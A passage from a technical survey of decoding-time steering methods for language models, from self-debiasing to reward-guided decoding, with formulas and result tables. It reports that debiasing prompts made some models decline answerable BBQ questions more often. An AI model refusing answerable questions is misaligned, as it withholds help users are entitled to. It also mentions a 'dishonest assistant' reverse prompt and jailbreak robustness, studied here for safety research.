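The self-diagnosis prompt puts the text in quotation marks and then adds a question such as "Question: Does the above text contain a threat? Answer:". Call the whole prompt $q$. The method compares the probabilities of two possible next tokens and ignores the rest:

$$P(\text{attribute}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid q)}{P(\text{Yes} \mid q) + P(\text{No} \mid q)}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" has 0.02, the estimate is 0.75, even though the model would most likely have continued with some other word.

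Schick and colleagues tested this on sentences GPT-2 had generated, using six attributes that Perspective API scores. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring sentences. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, was right 72.7% of the time on average. The largest version of Google's T5, with 11 billion, reached 87.3%, although it was judging GPT-2's text rather than its own.

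Sentences from the two extremes are easier to classify than borderline ones, so these figures probably overstate the models' ability. The labels are also imperfect. For toxicity, GPT-2 XL's estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with Perspective API's scores, and Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between human annotators and the same scores. The second figure comes from a different and much smaller sample, so the similar correlations do not show that GPT-2 XL judges toxicity as well as people do.

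Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt severely reduced accuracy for almost all the models, while replacing single words in the question made little difference. When the prompt asked about "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models did no better than chance, but the larger ones still did reasonably well.

### Self-debiasing and the decay formula

To steer the model, the program adds a line such as "The following text contains a threat:" before the text so far, $c$. Call the result $c^{-}$. This line encourages the unwanted attribute, so threatening tokens become more probable. The program runs the model on both versions and takes the difference for each token:

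$$\Delta(w) = P(w \mid c) - P(w \mid c^{-})$$

It then multiplies the original probability by

$$m(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta(w) \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta(w)} & \text{if } \Delta(w) < 0 \end{cases}$$

and rescales. A token keeps its probability before rescaling unless the encouraging line raised it. The decay constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the method penalises a rise.

In the toy case, suppose that the encouraging line changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

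| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| With the encouraging line | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Difference $\Delta$ | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda = 50$ | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

B stays 1.5 times as likely as C at both settings. An expert contrast would have favoured C, because the encouraging line made C less likely. The multiplier here never exceeds 1, so a rare nonsense token cannot come to dominate the distribution.

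The formula uses the difference between two probabilities, whereas DExperts uses their ratio. It therefore penalizes a word only slightly if its probability stays small, even when that probability rises many times over. At $\lambda = 10$, token A has a multiplier of 0.37 although it rises by only a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6. A slur that rises a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, has a multiplier of 0.91. This weakness probably mattered little in the main experiment, which used beam search and so followed only the most probable continuations. It would matter more with random sampling, where many rare words each have a small chance of being chosen.

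Schick and colleagues give two reasons not to simply tell the model what to avoid. First, language models of the time often misunderstood negation. Second, people usually announce that a text is not racist only when it could be taken for racist, so the line "The following text is not racist:" makes "the sun is shining" an unlikely continuation. The indirect method leaves the relative probabilities of such harmless words unchanged.

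To suppress several attributes at once, the program runs one encouraging prompt for each and uses the lowest value of $\Delta$. Each attribute therefore adds another run of the model per token.

### How much toxicity it removed

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL on 1,225 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that reliably lead models to toxic text. The method suppressed all six attributes at the same time. The table gives the share of continuations that Perspective API rated as having each attribute.

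| Attribute | GPT-2 XL | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 50$ | $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 61.1% | 45.7% | 34.7% | 29.5% |
| Severe toxicity | 51.1% | 35.9% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Sexually explicit | 36.1% | 28.0% | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Threat | 16.2% | 11.3% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Profanity | 53.5% | 39.1% | 29.2% | 24.6% |
| Identity attack | 18.2% | 13.0% | 9.3% | 6.5% |
| Average | 39.4% | 28.8% | 20.8% | 17.6% |

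At the strongest setting, every attribute became less than half as common, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 17.5 to 21.4. This perplexity measures how well the model predicts human text, so it is not comparable with those reported for DExperts, which were measured on generated text.

Three crowdworkers also rated each continuation of 100 openings. Averaged over the six attributes, the share of texts they rated as problematic fell from 25.2% to 12.7%. The proportional drop was about the same in Perspective API's ratings, from 43.8% to 19.7%. The crowdworkers judged the steered text slightly more fluent.

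Banning a list of 403 words was about as effective as self-debiasing at $\lambda = 10$, with an average of 27.2%, and combining the two lowered the average to 22.2%. Replacing the full descriptions with keywords such as "rude" and "violent" made self-debiasing less effective. The average with keywords was 22.3% at $\lambda = 100$, worse than with the full descriptions at $\lambda = 50$.

At the strongest setting, nearly three in ten continuations were still toxic. Schick and colleagues write that their two methods "only reduce and do not eliminate corpus-based bias", and they warn against relying on self-debiasing alone. In one example, the opening quoted a man starting to threaten someone, and GPT-2 XL repeated the same death threat over and over. The continuation was identical with $\lambda = 10$. The formula has little effect in such cases because the encouraging line can raise a token's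 probability by at most 0.02 if it is already 0.98, so the multiplier cannot fall below 0.82.

### Whether recognising a fault is enough to avoid it

Schick and colleagues treat the ability to recognise an attribute as necessary for steering away from it. Their diagnosis test therefore suggests that self-debiasing should fail on the smallest GPT-2. But Park and Rudzicz, who borrowed the decay formula for their trained anti-expert, also ran the original self-debiasing method on that model, and the share of toxic continuations fell from 38.9% to 31.7%. Steering seems to require less than diagnosis, because the encouraging line only has to push probabilities in the right direction, while the diagnosis prompt requires the model to handle a question about a quoted text. Size still appears to help, since the reduction was about a fifth for the small model and about half for GPT-2 XL at the strongest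 setting, though the two experiments were separate.

Recognizing bias is not enough to eliminate it either. Schick and colleagues tested two sizes of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence in 50% of pairs. With $\lambda = 50$, this share fell from 60.5% to 56.8% for the smaller BERT, from 59.7% to 56.4% for the larger one and from 65.5% to 58.8% for RoBERTa.

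For sexual orientation, however, all three models got worse, with the smaller BERT's score rising from 67.9% to 77.4%. One sentence pair applies the same insult to gay men and to straight men. The encouraging line in this test states that the text discriminates against people because of their sexual orientation, which is true of both sentences. A model could therefore recognise the discrimination perfectly without favouring the less stereotyped sentence.

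Another problem is that the encouraging line also raises the probability of harmless words. Threats often address someone directly, so an encouraging line about threats might raise the probability of "you" from 0.40 to 0.43. At $\lambda = 100$, this small rise gives a multiplier of 0.05. Schick and colleagues found that the method is often too aggressive with harmless words, and they link this to the higher perplexity on Wikipedia text. The method also scores each token using only the preceding text, so it may suppress a token that the rest of the sentence would have made acceptable.

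### Reverse prompts for instruction-tuned models

GPT-2 and T5 were not chat assistants. A chat model usually runs with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's question. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, adapt the idea to these models with reverse prompt contrastive decoding (ROSE). They run the model once with an ordinary system prompt that asks for safe and honest answers, and once with a reverse prompt that describes a dishonest assistant with no moral or legal limits. If $z_s(w)$ and $z_r(w)$ are the logits from the two runs, the new logit is

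$$z'(w) = z_s(w) - \alpha\, z_r(w)$$

which means that

$$P'(w) \propto \frac{P_s(w)}{P_r(w)^{\alpha}}$$

This is closer to an anti-expert than to the decay formula, because it also raises the probability of tokens that are unlikely under the reverse prompt. With the toy probabilities from the table above and $\alpha = 0.7$, the probabilities of A, B and C become about 0.30, 0.29 and 0.42. C is now the most probable token, although A was the most probable under both prompts.

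The formula also limits how large $\alpha$ can be. When the two prompts give the same logits, the new logit is $(1-\alpha)$ times the old one. At $\alpha = 1$ every token would then be equally likely, and above 1 the least likely token would become the most likely. Zhong and colleagues got the best results at 0.5 for written answers and 0.7 for multiple-choice questions, and performance fell at 1.1.

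ROSE raised the safety score of Alpaca-13B, an early instruction-tuned model, from 71.5 to 85.0 on 200 dangerous questions, with ChatGPT as the judge. With the reverse prompt alone, the model scored 18.0. On CValues, a Chinese multiple-choice test of responsible behaviour, the improvement varied by model.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Without ROSE | With ROSE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
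| Llama-2-7B | None | 56.48 | 63.03 | 6.55 |
| Alpaca-7B | Instructions | 68.81 | 72.49 | 3.68 |
| Safety-LLaMA-7B | Instructions and safety examples | 72.55 | 74.53 | 1.98 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | Instructions and human feedback | 75.82 | 79.56 | 3.74 |
| InternLM-chat-7B | Instructions and human feedback | 85.28 | 85.92 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-chat-7B | Instructions and human feedback | 89.19 | 89.25 | 0.06 |

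Training with human feedback does not make ROSE useless, as Llama-2-chat shows. But the two models that already scored above 85 gained almost nothing.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the model's knowledge of harm. Zhong and colleagues tested a reverse prompt of random words about a pineapple-scented juggler. It raised Alpaca-7B's CValues score from 68.80 to 71.72, about four fifths of the gain from the dishonest-assistant prompt. Subtracting a run with an irrelevant prompt may simply strengthen the effect of the ordinary system prompt. But on a second benchmark, SafetyBench, the juggler prompt gave no improvement, while the dishonest-assistant prompt raised scores by about one point. Reverse prompts that did more damage on their own also tended to give larger gains in ROSE, so the prompt's content matters to some extent.

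### Correction by instruction alone

*Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name for a simpler method that prompts the model to correct itself. This is not output rectification, because the method doesn't edit the token probabilities. In one version, the model first explains which possible answers rely on invalid assumptions, and then answers. In the other, it answers first, and a second prompt tells it to remove bias and answer again.

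They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 15,556 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. A typical question describes a Black student and a white student, one aiming for an A and the other hoping to pass, and asks which one wants the A. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score is

$$(1 - \text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2\,n_{\text{biased}}}{m} - 1\right)$$

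where $m$ counts the answers that name one of the two people and $n_{\text{biased}}$ counts those that follow the stereotype. The score fell from 0.136 to 0.045 with explanations and to 0.023 with the second prompt. The second prompt corrected a wrong answer in 19.5% of cases and spoiled a right one in 4.5%.

All these questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so a model that always declined to choose would get a perfect score of 0. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) added the BBQ questions whose text does provide enough information to answer them.

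| Model | Instruction | Correct, unclear text | Correct, clear text | "Unknown", clear text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 44.9% | 44.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Answer again without bias | 34.5% | 55.1% | 16.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Reason step by step | 62.0% | 32.7% | 43.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 35.9% | 77.3% | 13.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Answer again without bias | 42.0% | 67.7% | 18.0% |
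| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Reason step by step | 85.3% | 37.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 78.6% | 89.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answer again without bias | 87.4% | 64.7% | 30.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reason step by step | 98.0% | 71.5% | 26.8% |

In most rows, the instruction made the model decline more often whether or not the text contained the answer. With the second prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 9 points on unclear questions and lost 24 on clear ones. The same prompt had the opposite effect on Llama-2, so it is hard to predict how a new model will respond.

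Yang, Zhan and colleagues also repeated the diagnosis test. Llama-2-7B-Chat identified biased answers well, but it also labelled over 90% of unbiased answers as biased, perhaps because it reacts to sensitive keywords. The 2021 experiment could have hidden this problem, because Schick and colleagues used 2,000 labelled examples to set the threshold for a "yes". A model that gives "yes" too high a probability for every text can still rank the texts correctly, and adjusting the threshold corrects for the excess.

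### Whether newer models still need the probability edit

Instructions work better on newer models, at least by the usual measures. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of instruction with four kinds of training on seven models. On BBQ, instructing models to reason step by step to avoid bias raised the share of answers that did not follow the stereotype from 46.9% to 92.5% for GPT-4o mini and from 50.3% to 92.0% for Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B was trained with DPO instead, the share was 45.9%. Instructions also worked better on larger models in tests of five sizes of Qwen2.5. However, they used only questions whose text leaves the answer unclear, so their score misses the evasive answers that models give when the text makes the answer clear.

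The wording of the instruction still matters. *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that step-by-step reasoning alone does little to reduce bias and can even bring stereotypes into the reasoning, so the prompt should explicitly ask for an unbiased answer. *Self-Debias* (2026) uses a prompted review of the first answer as a baseline for models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

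*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives better evidence that self-correction can improve decisions, because it measures accuracy. It concerns models that evaluate other models' answers and may favour answers that are long or cite an authority. When Gemma 4 26B criticised its own first judgement for a preference for length and then judged again, its accuracy rose from 0.764 to 0.916. Across the models and biases in the study, this procedure was usually the most accurate and rarely did worse than an ordinary prompt. These results are for biases in evaluation and may not apply to social stereotypes.

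None of these comparisons includes an edit to the token probabilities. Zhong and colleagues did compare ROSE with instructed self-correction, and ROSE was clearly safer on all three benchmarks, but they used Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model than those in the later studies. ROSE also made Llama-2-chat's answers safer when the question came with a jailbreak, text written to override the model's safety training. So an edit may still be useful when something else in the prompt competes with the instruction, because the program applies the subtraction at every token, whatever the user writes.

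## Replacing the attribute with a learned preference score

An annotator can say whether a text contains a threat or whether two lines rhyme. But helpfulness is a matter of degree, so researchers usually show people two answers and ask which is better. A reward model trained on many of these choices can score any finished text, and steering then makes high-scoring texts more probable. This is difficult because the program has to choose each token before there is a finished text to score.

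### From comparisons to a target distribution

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If $R(x)$ is the reward of text $x$, the probability that a person prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ is

$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(R(x_1) - R(x_2))\right)}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained a reward model on 112,000 pairs of assistant responses, and it picked the preferred response in 74.58% of the validation pairs. No reward model could agree with everyone, because people disagree about which response is better. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites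 two studies in which annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

A model that only maximised the average reward would put all its probability on the single best text, as Korbak and colleagues point out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the base model $P$. It looks for the distribution $Q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R(x)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

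where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best choice is the distribution from which Mitchell and colleagues derived emulated fine-tuning, written here with the constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$P^{*}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for $R(x)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

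$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P^{*})$$

The first term does not depend on $Q$, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $Q$ equals $P^{*}$.

For example, suppose the base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 2. With $\beta = 1$ the target probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. With $\beta = 0.5$ they are 0.14 and 0.86.

Bayes' rule for an attribute is a special case of this formula. If $\exp(R(x)/\beta)$ equals $P(a \mid x)$, the probability that text $x$ has attribute $a$, then $Z$ equals $P(a)$ and the target is $P(x \mid a)$. For a yes-or-no rule, such as a ban on curse words, $\exp(R(x)/\beta)$ is either 1 or 0.

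Fine-tuning and steering can therefore aim at the same distribution. Korbak and colleagues use this to distinguish choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly. The methods that follow differ mainly in how well they approximate the target.

### How much weight each token should get

Let $G(c)$ be the average of the exponentiated reward over all the ways the base model could finish the text $c$:

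$$G(c) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid c)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(cy)}{\beta}\right)$$

Under the target, the texts that begin with $c$ have a total probability of $P(c)\,G(c)/Z$. Dividing the total for $cw$ by the total for $c$ gives the probability of the next token:

$$P^{*}(w \mid c) = P(w \mid c)\,\frac{G(cw)}{G(c)}$$

This is FUDGE's rule with $G$ in place of $F$, and it is exact for the same reason. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) derives it for a general score on finished texts. The score may come from a preference model, a classifier or a program that checks answers. Because $G$ can only be estimated, the paper's method generates several texts in parallel, copies the promising ones along the way and uses the true score at the end to correct the weights.

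A reward model trained on finished texts scores only the text so far, like an ordinary toxicity classifier, so it does not provide $G$. Averaging its rewards over continuations would not give $G$ either, because $G$ averages the exponentials of the rewards.

An example in *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it can matter whether rewards are averaged before or after they are exponentiated. After a safe token, every continuation earns a reward of 0.1. After a risky one, 5% of the base model's continuations earn 1 and the rest earn 0, averaging 0.05. Suppose the two tokens are equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$. Dividing each reward by $\beta$, exponentiating and then averaging gives about 2.7 for the safe token and 1,102 for the risky one, so the target chooses the risky token 99.8% of the time. Averaging the rewards first gives 2.7 and 1.6, so the safe token would have a probability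 of 62%.

The average reward is taken over continuations written by the unsteered base model. But the program will also steer the later tokens, so after the risky token it will nearly always produce the good continuation. With $\beta = 1$, both rules choose the safe token about half the time, so ignoring the later steering matters most when steering is strong.

### ARGS: scoring a prefix as if it were finished

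Khanov and colleagues use an ordinary reward model on prefixes anyway. For each of the base model's $k$ most probable tokens, ARGS computes

$$\log P(w \mid c) + \kappa\,R(cw)$$

and usually picks the token with the highest total. The weight $\kappa$ sets the strength of the steering. The method needs no training beyond the reward model itself, but each token takes one pass of the base model and $k$ passes of the reward model. With $k = 10$ and a base model of 2.7 billion parameters, generation took 1.9 times as long as without steering.

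ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over always choosing the most probable token, and GPT-4 rated its answers as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. Against top-k sampling, GPT-4 rated them as better or equal in only 54.33%. Since that percentage includes ties, ARGS may have won no more often than it lost.

On a second dataset, ARGS had an average reward of 5.98. Fine-tuning reached 5.88 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 5.65 with DPO. However, the same model that guided ARGS also measured the reward, which gives ARGS an advantage over DPO.

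The result was very different when *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) used an outside judge. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts, and ARGS beat DPO on 24.4% of them and lost on 70.7%. In another *GenARM* experiment, ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses got longer. *LLMdoctor* (2026) had to cut ARGS's reward weight from 1.5 to 0.4 to avoid incoherent text when a weaker model guided a stronger one.

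### Why prefix scores can be arbitrary

In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model trained only on pairs of finished texts may give a prefix any score, because the training loss does not constrain prefix scores. In the extreme case, a model could score every prefix 0 and give finished texts their correct rewards. This model would fit the data perfectly, but with it ARGS would steer only the last token.

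The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network may still generalise sensibly to prefixes. In the paper's own summarisation test, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57, so the prefix scores must have contained useful information.

Rashid and colleagues propose PARGS, a method that trains the reward model on prefixes as well. If people preferred one answer to another, every prefix of the preferred answer counts as preferred to the prefix of the same length from the other. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefixes' scores then gives the probability that the first prefix leads to the preferred answer.

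They measured rewards with a separate model on 100 samples per task, using GPT-2 Large for summaries, Llama-2-7B for dialogue and Zephyr-7B for general instructions.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |
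| Best of ten samples | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries, but for dialogue the gap between PARGS and ARGS is smaller than the standard error of either score. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to fine-tuning with DPO for 59% of summaries and 65% of general instructions, but for only 27% of dialogues, and judged another 14% of dialogues ties. Choosing the best of ten ordinary samples beat PARGS by a wide margin on two of the three tasks.

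PARGS also needs one reward-model pass per candidate, so the computation it adds depends on the reward model's size relative to the base model's. With ten candidates, steering added 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT-2 Large but 0.47 times for Llama-2-7B, whose reward model was about 20 times smaller. Best-of-ten sampling always adds nine times the base model's computation.

The new scores are meaningful, but they are still not $G$. Rashid and colleagues prove that PARGS's token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two different targets, one for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes a token shorter. These probabilities may not match those of any single fine-tuned model. Rashid and colleagues accept this because computing the exact probabilities would require the same intractable sum over continuations as FUDGE's $F$. In the earlier example, PARGS would favour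 the safe token over the risky one because the safe token's continuations would win slightly more than half of the comparisons.

### Controlled Decoding: forecasting the reward

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate model to forecast the reward. Their value function $U(c)$ is the average reward if the base model finishes the text $c$, and they steer with

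$$P'(w \mid c) \propto P(w \mid c)\,\exp(\lambda\,U(cw))$$

where $\lambda$ sets the steering strength. They show that this rule is optimal for an objective defined one token at a time. That objective counts the reward expected if the base model writes everything after the next token, so its solution differs from $P^{*}$.

One way to train the value function $U$ extends FUDGE from labels to numeric scores. The base model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and $U$ learns to predict the final score from every prefix. The other way, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's value must equal the average value after one more token. CD-Q can learn from existing text, but training needs the base model's next-token probabilities. During generation, $U$ runs once per token.

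Token-by-token steering worked well when the reward was the length of the answer, but for helpfulness and harmlessness it barely improved on the other methods. Mudgal and colleagues got much better results by sampling $K$ continuations of up to 32 tokens from the unchanged base model, keeping the one with the highest value and repeating. This blockwise version beat PPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, although it did not match choosing the best of $K$ whole answers. It can need fewer samples than that method, since with length as the reward, six candidates per block did about as well as choosing the best of 50 complete answers.

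The blockwise version chooses among samples without changing the token probabilities, so its success is not evidence for output rectification in the strict sense. The value function may have been too inaccurate for finer control. On unseen pairs of finished answers, it identified the preferred one only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it learned from.

Rashid and colleagues object that a value function predicts how one base model's continuations will score, so it must be retrained for every new model. But Mudgal and colleagues used theirs with two other models in Google's PaLM 2 family without retraining it, and the blockwise version remained about as good as best-of-$K$. The blockwise version also worked on a model already tuned with DPO, where it did about as well with 8 candidates as it did with 32 on the untuned model.

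Token-level Controlled Decoding did no better on this kind of dialogue data with a newer model. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that the plain version did not improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct with any of the reward models or steering strengths tested.

### Q♯: forecasting the whole range of rewards

Zhou and colleagues estimate $G$ itself. Their method, Q♯, learns how probable each possible final reward is, and the average of the exponentials follows from that. For a mathematics problem the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the method only has to learn the probability $p$ of a correct answer:

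$$G = 1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}$$

Q♯ usually sets $\beta = 0.1$, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ about 22,000, so $G$ is almost proportional to $p$ unless $p$ is tiny. Its rule is then nearly the same as FUDGE's. Controlled Decoding uses $e^{10p}$ in place of $G$. If one token leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, Q♯ multiplies the first token's odds relative to the second by 2, and Controlled Decoding multiplies them by about 55.

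The training data also differ. A steered model reaches prefixes that the base model rarely writes, and forecasts trained only on the base model's text may be wrong there. Q♯ therefore has the current steered model start each answer and the base model finish it, then records the final reward. Two rounds of this data collection were enough.

In the next table, a one-billion-parameter model steers Llama models of eight billion parameters. Drift is the divergence from the base model.

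| Base model | Problems | Unsteered accuracy | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | Drift, Controlled Decoding | Drift, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | School arithmetic | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3 | Competition | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 | School arithmetic | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3.1 | Competition | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.80 | 8.69 |

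Q♯ was only slightly more accurate than Controlled Decoding, but it drifted less than half as much. The same small guide raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the competition problems from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a three-billion-parameter guide raised it to 64.1%. Sampling more answers helped more than steering. Taking the most common of eight unsteered answers gave Llama 3.1 8B 57.0% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for one steered answer.

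Unlike these tests, an artificial one compares Q♯ with fine-tuning. The model is given a graph of several paths that leave the same centre and has to write out the path to a given end point. After ordinary pretraining, it picks a first step at random and follows that path. Q♯ and Controlled Decoding corrected this almost completely. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, left accuracy at chance or below, and DPO reduced it to zero.

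The Llama models here are not reasoning models, which are trained to write long solutions before answering. *TARo* (2026) moves toward reasoning by combining the base model with a reward model trained for reasoning. A small router sets how the two are combined at each token.

### GenARM: a reward that splits into tokens

Xu and colleagues build the reward out of token scores from the start. Their reward model is itself a language model, with next-token distribution $\rho$, and the reward of a text is the sum of its log-probabilities:

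$$R(x) = \sum_{t} \log \rho(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Training uses the usual pairs of finished answers and adjusts $\rho$ until the preferred answer has the higher sum. The steering rule is

$$P'(w \mid c) \propto P(w \mid c)\,\rho(w \mid c)^{1/\beta}$$

Generating each token takes one pass of the base model and one of the reward model, which scores the whole vocabulary at once. When both models had seven billion parameters, generating 128 tokens took 7.28 seconds, compared with 7.74 for ARGS. Transfer-Q, which generates 20 further tokens after each of ten candidates before scoring them, took 130.53 seconds.

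Restricting the reward to this form loses no generality in principle. One can turn any reward into a log-probability by exponentiating it, dividing by the sum of the exponentiated rewards over all answers to the same prompt, and taking the logarithm. This shifts the reward of every answer to that prompt by the same amount, so the predicted preferences and the target stay the same.

This proof covers whole texts, but GenARM rescales the probabilities at every token, which is an approximation, as in emulated fine-tuning. The exact rule would multiply each token's weight by one more factor,

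$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid cw)\,\rho(y \mid cw)^{1/\beta}$$

which measures how well the continuations that the base model is likely to write suit the reward model. GenARM leaves this factor out.

The approximation still worked well in practice. The table shows how GPT-4 judged it against DPO on the 300 prompts. Every comparison used a base model with seven billion parameters.

| Method | Beat DPO | Tied | Lost to DPO |
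|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

GenARM leads DPO by about nine prompts, so the two are best regarded as equal. In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reward model steered models from the Tulu 2 family. GenARM did better than DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly as well at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it closed more than 70% of the gap between the untuned model and the DPO-tuned one. At every size, it also beat choosing the best of 16 samples with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model.

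### Changing the weights of several preferences

A fine-tuned model has one balance between helpfulness and harmlessness built into its weights. With GenARM, a user can change the balance for each request. Xu and colleagues train one reward model $\rho_i$ per preference and give each an exponent $\theta_i$:

$$P'(w \mid c) \propto P(w \mid c)\prod_i \rho_i(w \mid c)^{\theta_i}$$

In the experiment, the helpfulness exponent runs from 0 to 1 and the harmlessness exponent from 5 to 0, and the first plus a fifth of the second always equals 1. The toy case, where A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, illustrates the effect. Suppose the helpfulness model gives these tokens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the harmlessness model gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.

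| Helpfulness exponent | Harmlessness exponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 5 | less than 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In a real prompt, someone asked how to post tweets that look as if they come from the president. A DPO model trained only for helpfulness explained how to do it, and one trained only for harmlessness refused. GenARM with equal exponents advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

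A partial substitute for fine-tuning is to train one model per preference and average the models' weights in the desired proportions. On 500 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than weight averaging, and did about as well as reinforcement learning repeated for each balance of the two. It could also steer a 65-billion-parameter model with 7-billion-parameter reward models, whereas both alternatives would have required training the larger model.

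Mudgal and colleagues found that steering towards helpful and harmless answers also made the answers longer. They corrected this by giving length its own adjustable weight and making it negative. Answers returned to their usual length, but lost some of the improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness.

GenARM has to run a separate reward model for each preference. *PARM* (2025) instead uses a single reward model, which combines sets of parameters for the different preferences according to the desired balance. *UniARM* (2026) also aims to replace the separate reward models with one.

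## What steering costs in fluency, task performance and computing time

Yi and colleagues claim that output rectification can significantly harm a model's performance on other tasks. The experiments that bear on this claim measure four different costs:

- Output perplexity: how surprising the steered text is to another language model.
- Held-out perplexity: how surprising ordinary human text is to the steered model.
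- Task accuracy: how often the steered model gives the right answer on tasks that have nothing to do with the attribute.
- Computing cost: the extra time and memory that steering needs.

Research on steering usually judges quality by output perplexity, but a method can do well on that measure and badly on the others.

### Output perplexity and held-out perplexity

Suppose that human writers use two words equally often at the same point in a sentence, and the base model gives each word a probability of 0.5. Human text then has a perplexity of 2 under this model. Steering changes the two probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01. The steered text still has an output perplexity of 2, because the unsteered model gives either word a probability of 0.5. But human text now has a perplexity of about 10 under the steered model, because half of its words have a probability of only 0.01. Output perplexity is calculated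 only on text the steered model writes, so it cannot detect that the model has stopped using certain words.

Yang and colleagues at first measured only output perplexity, as DExperts had. They later added a test on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table includes their own method, UDDIA, which adjusts a few of the model's parameters during generation.

| Base model | Method | Output perplexity | Held-out perplexity |
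|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | none | 25.45 | 22.79 |
| GPT-2 Large | DExperts | 32.41 | 45,707 |
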